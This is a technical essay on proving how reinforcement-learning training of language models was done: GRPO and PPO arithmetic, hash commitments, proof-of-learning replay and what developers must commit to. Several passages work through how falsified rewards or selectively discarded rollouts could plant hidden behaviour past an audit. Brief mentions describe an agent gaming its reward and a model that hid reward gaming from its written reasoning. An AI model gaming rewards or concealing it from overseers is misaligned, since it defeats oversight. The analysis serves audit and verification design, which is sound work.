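# Reward models, critics, reference policies and human labels: what a proof of reinforcement-learning training must commit to

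## How a reinforcement-learning step is computed and recorded

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring process rates them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of language models first used reinforcement learning widely to fit chatbots to human preferences. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, they have also used it at large scale to train models that reason at length about mathematics and code.

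A proof of training is evidence about how a developer produced a particular set of weights. In the schemes most relevant here, the developer keeps a transcript of the run, and an auditor recomputes some of the recorded steps to check that they give the same weights. These schemes were first developed for training on a fixed dataset. A reinforcement-learning run is harder to document because each weight update depends on scores and averages that are computed only during the run.

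### One step, from prompt to new weights

The model being trained is called the policy. A step starts with a prompt, and the policy generates several responses to it, called rollouts. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the scoring with the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The correct answer is 77. Suppose the policy generates four rollouts. The first ends in 77, the second includes 1 as a prime and ends in 78, the third omits 2 and ends in 75, and the fourth omits 19 and ends in 58. A checker, which is a program that computes rewards, extracts each final answer and returns 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. The rewards are therefore (1, 0, 0, 0).

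Raw rewards are a noisy training signal, so most methods first subtract a baseline, an estimate of the policy's expected reward. The result, after any rescaling, is the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method popular for reasoning models, uses the group's average reward as the baseline and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58.

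The optimiser then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the correct rollout and lowers the probability of those in the other three, each in proportion to its advantage. In practice it does this for many prompts at once. This produces new weights, which the next step uses to sample its rollouts.

Even in this small example, the advantages depend on a convention that the method's name does not specify. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation, which gives the figures above. Dividing by the group size minus one, the other common convention, gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, each about 13% smaller in magnitude. An auditor who guessed the wrong convention would fail to reproduce an honestly computed step.

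### The policy gradient, PPO and GRPO

Write $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives to token $a_t$, where $s_t$ is the prompt together with everything generated so far. Let $\tau$ be a whole rollout, $p_\theta(\tau)$ its probability and $R(\tau)$ its reward. Training tries to maximise the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

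The awkward part is that the weights influence $J$ only through which rollouts turn up. Lambert derives the way round this from the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the gradient of an average into an average that the developer can estimate from samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) \cdot R(\tau)\right]$$

The probability of a rollout is a product: the chance of the prompt, then for each token the policy's probability and the chance of whatever the surroundings do in reply. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain $\theta$, so the rest drop out on differentiation. With the advantage $A_t$ in place of the raw reward, the policy gradient is

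$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in weight space that makes token $a_t$ more likely. The size of the advantage scales the step along this direction, and its sign determines whether the step makes the token more or less likely. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the average direction, as long as the baseline does not depend on the token chosen. The average is unchanged because the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to one whatever the weights are, so the gradient of that sum is zero and the baseline's contribution averages to zero.

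Generating rollouts is expensive, and developers like to take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first of those steps the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the rollouts. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method behind much of the early work on chatbots, corrects for the mismatch and limits how far it can grow:

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{old}}}$$

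Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $a_t$ under the current policy, $p_t^{\text{old}}$ is its probability under the old policy, which generated the batch, and $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number that the developer sets. If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token has advantage 1.73, the objective rises until the token is 20% more likely than at sampling time. It then stays flat at about 2.08, and the token stops contributing to the gradient. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its probability has fallen by 20%. If such a token has become more likely instead, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient still pushes the token's probability down. An auditor replaying a later gradient step on the same batch therefore needs the old policy's probabilities as well as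 the current weights.

PPO normally takes its advantages from a critic, a second network that predicts future reward and gives each token its own baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, did away with the critic and let the average reward of the group stand in for it. The method raised the score of a model with seven billion weights from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems. For a prompt $q$ and $G$ rollouts $o_1, \dots, o_G$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the objective is

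$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\frac{1}{G\,|o_i|}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\right)\right]$$

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r$ without a subscript stands for all $G$ rewards in the group. The expectation is over prompts and the rollouts sampled for them, $|o_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the PPO ratio for token $t$ of rollout $i$. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage. The original objective also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits this penalty, as does the formula above, and Lambert reports that it is now left out of many reasoning runs.

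On the first gradient step of a batch every ratio equals 1 and the clipping does nothing. If the rollout that ended in 77 is 100 tokens long, the gradient of each of its tokens enters the sum with weight 1.73/(4 × 100), about 0.0043. A wrong rollout of 200 tokens contributes with weight −0.58/(4 × 200) per token, about −0.0007. Had all four rollouts earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would teach the policy nothing. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that this case does not end in a division by zero.)

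### Hashes, commitments and openings

A transcript is of little use if the developer can edit it after learning which steps the auditor wants to see. Cryptographic hash functions make such edits detectable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short digest, 256 bits in the common SHA-256 standard, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same digest. The developer commits to a file by publishing its digest early, and later opens the commitment by revealing the file. Anyone can then hash the file and compare the result with the published digest.

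The hash alone may not keep the file secret in the meantime. If a reward is either 0 or 1, an outsider could hash both values and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to attach a long random string to the value before hashing, and later reveal both together.

Training runs produce far too much data to reveal in one piece, so developers would commit with a Merkle tree, which lets them open single items. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, a system for auditing training that a customer has outsourced, write the commitment to an ordered list $X = (X_0, \dots, X_{n-1})$ as

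$$\text{MR}(X) = \text{MerkleRoot}\left(H(0 \,\|\, X_0),\ \dots,\ H(n-1 \,\|\, X_{n-1})\right)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. The position number inside each hash ties an item to its place in the list. With the records of the four rollouts as $X_0$ to $X_3$, the developer hashes each record, hashes the digests in pairs, and hashes the two results together into the root. Only the root needs publishing. To open $X_2$, the developer reveals that record, the digest of $X_3$ and the joint digest of $X_0$ and $X_1$, and the auditor recomputes the root from these. For a million records an opening takes about twenty digests.

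The order of events matters as much as the hashing. In OVIG, the training provider posts its Merkle roots before a public source of randomness selects the stretches of training that auditors will replay, so the provider can't predict the selection or alter the record afterwards. Commitments don't show that the recorded values are true, however, since a provider can also hash a false reward.

### Proof-of-learning and the training transcript

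The idea of proving training by replay goes back to Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. Their proof is a log with four parts. It holds checkpoints (copies of the weights saved every $k$ steps), the indices of the data points in each batch, signatures of those data points, and settings such as the learning rate and the optimiser. The signatures stop a developer from waiting until the audit and then inventing data that fits the checkpoints. To check a stretch of the run, the auditor loads a saved checkpoint $W_t$, carries out the next $k$ updates on the recorded data, and compares the result $W'_{t+k}$ with the recorded $W_{t+k}$. The stretch passes if

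$$d(W'_{t+k},\,W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance and $\delta$ a tolerance. An honest run needs the tolerance because computers round as they add, and different chips add the same numbers in different orders. To save effort the auditor replays only the largest updates in each pass through the data, where Jia and colleagues expected a forger's shortcuts to be easiest to spot.

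The log must also account for the run's initial weights. If they were chosen at random, a statistical test can check that they look like draws from the claimed distribution. If they came from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, which may in turn depend on an earlier one, and the chance that all the proofs pass is the product of their individual chances. Reinforcement learning of language models nearly always starts from an existing model, so its proof can be no stronger than the proof of the earlier training.

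Jia and colleagues were concerned with ownership disputes and outsourced training, so they guarded against someone trying to use less computation than honest training requires. A developer with something to hide from a regulator may be willing to use more. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, posed this version of the problem as "Proof-of-Training-Transcript", in which the developer must convince an overseer that a given transcript, including the settings, is the one that produced the weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, addressed the part about data. Their transcript consists of the ordered training data, the settings needed to reproduce the run, and the sequence of checkpoints.

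By then other researchers had broken the early scheme. Some synthesised data that, on replay, led from one chosen checkpoint to the next. Others falsified a modest share of the checkpoints and relied on the auditor being able to replay only a small part of the training. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, showed that a tolerance can let a false log pass. For a model trained on a given data point, they built a log, valid under the proof-of-learning rule, in which that point never appeared. At each step they looked for a substitute batch whose gradient came close to the real one. This worked for at least 98.8% of the points in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, two standard image collections, but failed for unusual points with no near neighbours.

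To counter data-forging attacks, Choi and colleagues used a random seed computed from the dataset to fix both the initial weights and the order of the data, instead of letting the developer choose them. An attacker who wants to plant a batch that pushes the weights in a chosen direction must know the weights at that step, but the data are settled before those weights exist. Their checks used as little as 1.3% of the original run's computation, but they offered no proof of security. Su and colleagues later designed an attack that got past both proof-of-learning and the 2023 protocol in at least one setting each. OVIG compares gradients instead of weights, against a margin measured on honest runs across ten kinds of chip, and none of the attacks its designers tried passed it.

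### Who would ask for such a proof

OVIG considers customers who rent computing power to adapt a model, and whose provider might skip work to save money or insert a backdoor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how rival governments could check each other's compliance with rules on large training runs. One option is to re-run parts of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides trust. The paper lists tests for code and data built to fool such partial re-runs among the unsolved problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that proof-of-learning and transcript protocols also still need research and development.

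Domestic regulators have the most immediate use for such proofs. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that rules which single out models by their training compute rely on developers' own reports. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) names the European Union's AI Act as a setting in which a developer has to give assurances about training. Annex XI of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep for the authorities, including "what the model is designed to optimise for". Under that text, the duty applies from August 2025 and does not require a cryptographic proof. But for a model trained by reinforcement learning, an honest answer to that item would describe the rewards, which are the part of the run that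 the replay schemes above do not cover.

### What replay leaves open

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the text supplies the right answer, so the text, the weights and the settings determine the whole update. OVIG depends on this. Its public task description fixes the batch, random seed and learning rate of every step before training begins, and the later randomness only selects which steps to inspect.

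Suppose the auditor is satisfied that the claimed policy wrote the four rollouts, but a dishonest developer records their rewards as (0, 1, 0, 0). The advantages become (−0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58), and the update trains the policy to answer 78. The developer commits to the weights, the rollouts, the settings and these rewards on time. When the auditor replays the step, they get the recorded weights, because the arithmetic is correct. To detect the false rewards, the auditor has to recompute them, which requires the checker and the reference answer of 77.

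Better proof technology alone would not detect a false reward. A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a proof of training as certifying that each forward pass, backward pass and weight update ran on the committed data and weights. Peigné and colleagues think a working version for pretraining large models is about three years away and would add a few per cent to the training computation. Such a proof would settle any dispute about rounding, but if the committed data included a false reward, it would certify only that the update was computed correctly from that reward.

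The defence that Choi and colleagues built also loses its footing. It works because the developer picks the data without knowing the weights that will meet them. In reinforcement learning the developer has the current weights and the finished rollouts in hand when the rewards come in, and can compute the gradient of each rollout before settling on its score. Free choice of the rewards amounts to a set of dials on known directions in weight space, one per rollout, and a large batch has thousands of rollouts. (GRPO's normalisation takes away a little of this freedom in each group.)

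The developer also cannot fix everything in advance, because the rollouts at step 500 depend on the weights after step 499, and those weights depend on every earlier reward. Shavit wrote in 2023 that it was not obvious how to extend his scheme to online reinforcement learning, because nobody can know the data ahead of time. Before the run starts, the developer can commit to the programs and models that will produce the rollouts and rewards, so that an auditor can later run them again. During the run, the developer can commit to the rollouts and rewards at each step, much as Peigné and colleagues propose to commit to intermediate results during pretraining.

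## Listing everything that can change the update

An auditor who replays a training step can learn only as much as the step's inputs allow, so the developer has to list those inputs before committing to anything. In reinforcement learning, most of the inputs affect the weights through the advantage, a single number per rollout, which makes them easy to leave out.

### What a free choice of advantages buys

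Write $g_i$ for what rollout $i$ adds to the gradient before the advantage multiplies it. This is the sum of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the rollout's tokens, divided by the group size and the rollout's length. On the first gradient step of a batch, the GRPO gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, g_i$$

The policy's weights and the generated text determine every $g_i$. If nothing constrains the $A_i$, the developer can produce any combination of these gradients, and replay will confirm it.

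The four rollouts on the sum of the primes below 20 have honest rewards (1, 0, 0, 0). Suppose the developer reports (0, 0, 0, 1) instead. The honest gradient is $1.73g_1 - 0.58(g_2+g_3+g_4)$, while the reported rewards give $1.73g_4 - 0.58(g_1+g_2+g_3)$, a difference of $2.31(g_4 - g_1)$. The policy now learns to answer 58 and avoid 77, and the step still replays perfectly. The group's average reward is 0.25 either way, so a chart of average reward over the run would look the same. Reporting (0, 1, 1, 1) would reverse the sign of every honest advantage, but it would raise the average to 0.75.

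GRPO's normalisation looks like a safeguard, because it forces the advantages in each group to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is a weak one. Suppose the developer wants to move the weights in some direction $v$, for instance towards a hidden behaviour. They compute $c_i = v \cdot g_i$, which measures how far each rollout's gradient points that way. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the advantages that move the weights furthest along $v$ under those two constraints are

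$$A_i = \frac{c_i - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)}$$

This is the GRPO formula with $c_i$ in place of the reward. So the developer only has to report $c_i$ as the reward, and the normalisation produces the best advantages.

The developer still can't produce every possible update. A batch of 1,024 rollouts offers at most 1,024 directions in a space of billions of dimensions, and all of them come from text that the policy wrote. A checker that returns only 0 or 1 narrows the choice further, because only 14 reward patterns for a group of four rollouts produce an update (four zeros or four ones don't). But 256 such groups allow $14^{256}$ combinations in one batch, and a run has many batches.

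### What proofs of supervised training cover

In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates example answers, so a proof of the training doesn't need to cover rewards. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents a zero-knowledge system that binds the data sources and their preprocessing, batch selection, the optimiser's arithmetic and the code's identity. Proving one step takes 17 to 31 seconds for small add-on weights, and an auditor can check the final proof in under 200 milliseconds. This list suits fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, but it doesn't include a reward, a judge or a baseline.

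The losses for supervised and reinforcement learning are mathematically similar. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a newer zero-knowledge protocol, covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning with one objective, a masked next-token loss, which weights each token's log-probability by 1 if the model should learn from that token and 0 if not. The policy gradient on fresh rollouts has the same form, except that the weight is the advantage, which can be any positive or negative number. A system that can prove the supervised update could in principle prove the reinforcement-learning update too if it were given the weights, but it would still lack evidence of where those weights came from.

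### The 2026 architecture and its list for reinforcement learning

The most developed plan for proving large training runs in zero knowledge is the one by Peigné and colleagues. It covers only the pretraining of dense models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. Before training, the developer publishes one digest:

$$h_{\text{commit}} = H\big(H(\text{arch\_spec}) \,\|\, \text{MerkleRoot}(\text{dataset}) \,\|\, \text{MerkleRoot}(w_0)\big)$$

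Here $w_0$ is the initial weights, and arch_spec is a private, machine-readable description of one complete training step, including the layers, numerical precision, batch size and random seeds. During training, the developer's chips also compute Merkle roots of six intermediate results per layer at every step. A device on the network hashes the traffic between machines so the developer can't make up consistent commitments for a computation that never happened. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer re-runs it and proves that sampled values match the roots and follow from one another by the declared operations. The auditor doesn't see the model's architecture.

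The plan opens with a "genesis proof". The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset, and the developer proves one full training step on them, starting from $w_0$. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because only the prompts, not the responses, exist before the run. Peigné and colleagues recognize the problem and list reinforcement learning as OP-11, one of their 13 open problems. They consider it an extension that doesn't require rebuilding their design.

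OP-11 asks for five additions:

- The developer commits to a random seed and sampling settings for each rollout.
- The proof checks that the stored rollout is the text that the committed policy produces from that seed.
- The specification points to a frozen reference policy, usually the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning.
- The specification contains the reward rule, or points to a separate commitment if the reward is a trained model.
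- For sampled tokens, the proof checks whether PPO's clipping switched off the gradient.

Peigné and colleagues recommend starting with rule-based rewards for mathematics and code, in the style of DeepSeek-R1, because no reward model then needs a proof. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes real training that used only rewards a program can check, partly because noise from a reward model could have dominated the gradient. The developers ran reinforcement learning twice, from different checkpoints and on different data mixes, so even this simple case would need two transcripts.

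According to Peigné and colleagues, no one has yet demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use, and they call it the riskiest milestone on their roadmap. The inventory is useful even without such a proof, because an auditor who replays training steps needs the same inputs.

### Chained commitments

When the reward comes from a trained model, OP-11 gives that model's training run its own digest and puts the digest in the policy's specification. For a reward model trained on preference labels, the digest would be

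$$h_{\text{RM}} = H\big(H(\text{spec}_{\text{RM}}) \,\|\, \text{MerkleRoot}(\text{labels}) \,\|\, \text{MerkleRoot}(w_0^{\text{RM}})\big)$$

If the developer later changes a single label, the root of the labels changes, which changes $h_{\text{RM}}$, the policy's specification and the digest that the developer published before the policy's run. The chain can continue backwards, since the reward model's initial weights came from an earlier run with its own digest.

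OP-11 relies on the digest $h_{\text{RM}}$, which fixes the reward model's starting weights, the data and the procedure for one step, but the rewards come from the finished weights. A developer could save the reward model at several points in its training, see how each version scores the policy's responses, and use the most convenient one. To prevent this, the policy's specification should cite the root of the finished reward model as well as $h_{\text{RM}}$. This is easy to add because the architecture already links the weights of successive steps in a chain of roots.

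A chain of dependencies can also end at something no one has committed to. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the reward model starts as a copy of a supervised model and learns from labelled pairs of that model's responses. An existing reward model labels the pairs for summarisation, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano labels them for general instructions. An academic team can commit to the labels it received from GPT-4.1 nano, but only OpenAI could open the model that produced them.

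### What OP-11 leaves out

OP-11 mentions PPO but not its critic. The critic has its own weights, optimiser and updates, and its predictions can change the sign of an advantage. If a rollout earns a reward of 0.6, the update makes the policy more likely to repeat it if the critic predicted 0.5, and less likely if it predicted 0.7. GRPO has no critic, which is one reason *KARL* (2026) gives for using it.

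Human preference labels are also missing, though a reward model's dataset root would cover them indirectly. That root fixes the content of each label but is not evidence that a person chose the label.

OP-11 has two categories for rewards, deterministic rules and models trained for the purpose, and a general language model prompted to grade responses fits neither. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes using such a judge to train a small model to write mathematical proofs. Its developers tested several judge models, sets of instructions and limits on how long the judge may reason, then chose GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for speed. Each of those choices can change a score. If a developer committed only to the judge's weights, they could still rewrite the rubric in its instructions halfway through the run.

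#### From verdicts to rewards

Even with a perfect checker, someone has to choose the reward for each verdict. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trains models on problems in Datalog, a logic-programming language, where the model must either prove that a statement follows from given facts or refute it. The checker sorts responses into four outcomes: a valid proof, a claim of provability with an invalid or missing proof, a valid refutation, and an invalid refutation. Some models first trained with rewards of (1, 0, 1, 0) for these outcomes. The main experiments used (1, $b$, $r$, 0), where $b$ and $r$ are adjustable.

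Suppose a group contains one response of each kind. Under (1, 0, 1, 0), the advantages are (1, −1, 1, −1), and the unsupported claim becomes less likely. With the illustrative values $b = 0.75$ and $r = 0.25$, the advantages are about (1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26). The policy then learns to bluff and to avoid valid refutations, even though the checker's four verdicts are the same. The commitment should therefore include the table of values as well as the checker's code. The same applies to checkers that give partial credit, such as the one in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), which scores programs in stages according to whether they build and whether they pass formal verification.

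Many rewards add several terms. For example, a reward might give 1 point for correctness and $w$ points for format. If one response is correct but badly formatted and another is wrong but well formatted, GRPO on this pair gives them advantages of (1, −1) when $w$ is below 1 and (−1, 1) when $w$ is above 1. The developer can therefore reverse which response is reinforced by editing one number in a configuration file. The way the terms are combined also matters. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent with a five-part reward. The agent learned to game a plain weighted sum, and Verma replaced the sum with a reward gated on correctness. If the gate rewards format only when the answer is right, the correct response in the example gets the higher reward for any $w$.

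Even a tiny length penalty can have a large effect on the update, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are correct and run to 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. Without a penalty, the advantages are all zero. Subtracting 0.001 per token from each reward changes them to (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). A penalty a hundred times smaller gives nearly the same advantages, because the penalty is the only source of variation in the rewards.

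At that scale, even the small constant that prevents division by zero matters. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* adds this constant to the variance before taking the square root. With a constant of one millionth and a penalty of 0.00001 per token, the shortest response gets an advantage of 1.00, whereas adding the constant after taking the root would give 1.34.

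#### Discarded rollouts and selected prompts

Discarding rollouts can do as much harm as falsifying scores, even though every score stays true. Suppose a developer wants to plant a phrase in the policy's responses. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, eight of them correct, and the phrase appears in half of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones. The developer discards the four correct responses without the phrase and the four wrong ones with it. That leaves four correct responses with the phrase, each with an advantage of 1, and four wrong responses without it, each with an advantage of −1. The auditor can re-run the checker on all eight and find no error, yet the update favours the phrase as consistently as it favours correct answers. To catch this, the auditor needs the discarded responses and a rule for discarding that the developer fixed before seeing them.

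Honest developers routinely discard data. QED-Nano's developers removed every problem that the starting model solved at least 70% of the time, along with problems that no rollout solved. Because the success rate has to be estimated from samples, this rule can keep a problem on one run and drop it on another. If the true rate is 65% and the developer draws eight samples, the estimate reaches the 70% threshold about 43% of the time. Someone who wanted to keep or drop that problem could redraw the eight samples until the estimate fell on the side they wanted, so the commitment also has to cover the seeds of the filtering stage.

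Filtering can also take place inside the training loop. In one experiment with a 1.7-billion-weight model, *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) estimates a target gradient from a small separate batch every fourth round, scores the training data against it and filters out data with negative scores. Selecting data separately for each layer gave higher final accuracy on MATH than standard GRPO, while selecting once for the whole model gave accuracy close to that of standard GRPO. With layer-by-layer selection, a record that a response "was used" would be ambiguous, because the response might have updated only some layers.

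The same issue arises earlier, when prompts are chosen. Some methods train a separate model to predict how hard each prompt will be for the current policy, and select prompts accordingly. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) sets out to improve these methods. The predictor learns from earlier rewards, so a false reward at step 50 can affect which prompts the policy sees at step 60. An auditor who wants to check the selection needs the predictor as well as the pool of prompts.

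#### Settings that only the code reveals

Two developers can agree on every reward and still compute different updates. The GRPO formula given earlier averages over the tokens of each response and then over responses, while *Honesty Is a Race* averages over all tokens together. If the response ending in 77 has 100 tokens and the three wrong ones have 200 each, switching from the first method to the second cuts the weight on each token of the correct response from 0.0043 to 0.0025 and slightly increases the size of the weight on each token of the wrong ones. Verma treats this kind of aggregation as a hidden source of length bias.

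Agents that use tools also need a mask, so that the policy isn't trained on text returned by a search engine or a terminal. PPO's ratio uses the old policy's probabilities, and the program that generates text may compute these differently from the program that trains the model. Verma reports that this happens in practice. The transcript should record which program's numbers went into the ratio. It should also list software versions, since an auditor with another version might not reproduce an honest step. *Honesty Is a Race* lists the versions of its training framework, text generator and numerical library.

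### Three tests for each object

For each object on the list, the developer and the auditor can ask whether it can change the update, whether the auditor can recompute it, and by when the developer must commit to it. An object that can't change the update needs no commitment. If the auditor can't recompute an object, a commitment shows only that the developer didn't alter it afterwards.

A developer must commit to each item before learning anything that would help them cheat. They must commit to the reward rule before the rollouts exist, since they could otherwise tune the rule to fit them. The recorded rewards have a later deadline, but the developer must still commit to them before learning which steps the auditor will inspect, so that they can't tailor the rewards to the audit. Sampling seeds also need an early deadline, because a dishonest developer could otherwise keep trying new ones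 until the policy wrote something useful.

| Object | How it can change the update | Can an auditor recompute it? | Deadline | In OP-11? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt pool and selection rule | Determines which gradients are available | Yes, with the seeds and any difficulty predictor | Before the run | No |
| Sampling seeds and settings | Determine the text of each rollout | Yes, if a committed rule generates them | Before the run | Yes |
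| Rollouts, including discarded ones | Supply the gradients $g_i$ | Yes, from the weights and seeds | At each step | Yes, but discarded ones not mentioned |
| Checker and its table of values | Sets the reward | Yes, if the program is deterministic | Before the run | Yes |
| Reward model | Sets the reward | Yes, from its finished weights | Before it scores anything | Yes |
| Prompted judge | Sets the reward | Only with its weights, instructions and settings | Before the run | No |
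| Human preference labels | Shape the reward model | No | Before reward-model training | No |
| Term weights, gates and length penalties | Can reverse an advantage | Yes | Before the run | No |
| Rules for discarding rollouts | Can plant a trait using true rewards | Yes, if the developer keeps every rollout | Before the run | No |
| Critic | Shifts or reverses advantages | Yes, from its weights at that step | Before the rollouts it scores | No |
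| Reference policy and KL coefficient | Pull the policy towards another model | Yes | Before the run, with any schedule of resets | Reference policy only |
| Normalisation, clipping, masks and loss averaging | Reweight tokens and rollouts | Yes | Before the run | Clipping only |
| Optimiser, software and hardware | Change the step size and the rounding | Yes, exactly or within a tolerance | Before the run | Optimiser and precision, in the base design |

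The specification can't always be final before the run, because developers find bugs in their reward code and fix them, and Verma's search agent went through five versions. A workable protocol would let the developer publish an amended specification between steps, provided it applies only to rollouts the policy hasn't yet generated. The auditor would then see each amendment and its date, and could ask why the developer made it.

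### What each scorer read

For every scoring call, the transcript should name the fields given to the scorer and include a digest of the exact input. The scorer's name and score are not enough to repeat the call, because the same judge with the same instructions can give different scores for different inputs. A reasoning model's response may contain long reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and a final answer. One scorer may be given only the answer and another the whole response, and a judge may also be given a reference solution that the policy did not have.

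The choice of fields can also change what the policy learns. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. In that run, the model wrote less about gaming its rewards, but its solutions showed more signs of it.

### How much there is to store

A full record is smaller than one might expect. Suppose a run produces a million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, and the developer stores each token as a four-byte number. The text takes

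$$10^6 \times 10^4 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 40 \text{ GB}$$

and one four-byte reward per rollout adds 4 MB. Recording five reward terms separately, so that an auditor can check the weights between them, takes 20 MB. A 32-byte digest for each rollout adds 32 MB, and the developer needs to publish only one root per step.

Values recorded for every token take more storage. At four bytes per token, the old policy's probabilities, the reference policy's probabilities and a critic's predictions would each add 40 GB, bringing the total, including the 40 GB of text, to about 160 GB. The auditor can recompute all three from committed weights, so the developer could store only digests and regenerate the values on request. If the developer discards half of the policy's responses, storing those too doubles the text to 80 GB.

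Model weights take far more space than rollouts and scores. Peigné and colleagues put one copy of a 405-billion-weight model at about 810 GB, and their design keeps a rolling window of 100 copies. A single copy is roughly 20 times the size of the text of all million rollouts. For a model of that size, a developer who has room to store the weights for an audit also has room to store every rollout and score.

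## Committing to rewards computed by a program

A checker is the easiest scorer to audit, because the auditor can run the same program on the same response and compare the scores. This works only if the developer commits to the source code and everything else that could change the score.

The settings of a mathematics answer checker can greatly change which answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes an audit that tested four checker configurations on rewrites of the reference answer. Each rewrite was mathematically identical to the original, as 0.5 is to 1/2. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9%. A developer who committed only to the library could still pick the more convenient configuration after seeing the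 rollouts.

### What the commitment contains

For a checker that runs code, the developer needs to commit to at least these items:

- the checker's source code and settings, including the part that extracts the program or answer from the response
- the container image, which is a frozen copy of the operating system and installed software, identified by its digest because a name can later point to different contents
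- the version of every library, including any that the tests install as they run
- the hidden tests or reference answers
- the time and memory limits, and the type of machine
- the random seeds of tests that generate their own inputs, and the order in which the tests run
- a snapshot of any outside service that the code contacts, such as a web page or a package index
- the rule for crashes and retries.

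With the Merkle root MR from earlier, the digest could be

$$h_{\text{checker}} = \text{MR}\big(\text{code},\ \text{image},\ \text{settings},\ \text{MR}(\text{tests}),\ \text{MR}(\text{snapshots})\big)$$

The developer puts the tests in their own tree and attaches a random string to each item, so it can open the tests for one task and keep the others secret.

The commitment should include time limits as final numbers. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) sets each limit at three times the reference solution's running time, but never below 10 seconds or above 30. If the reference solution takes 4 seconds on the developer's machine and 6 on the auditor's, this formula gives limits of 12 and 18 seconds.

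The rule for handling crashes can give a correct answer a negative advantage. *Code-A1* (2026) describes a system that retries a failed execution up to five times and then gives a reward of 0. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for training coding agents, instead gives failed executions no weight in the update. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are correct but the machine crashes while testing the last one. Scoring the crash as 0 gives advantages of (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73), so the update makes the policy less likely to produce the last response. Excluding the crash leaves three equal rewards, which produce no update.

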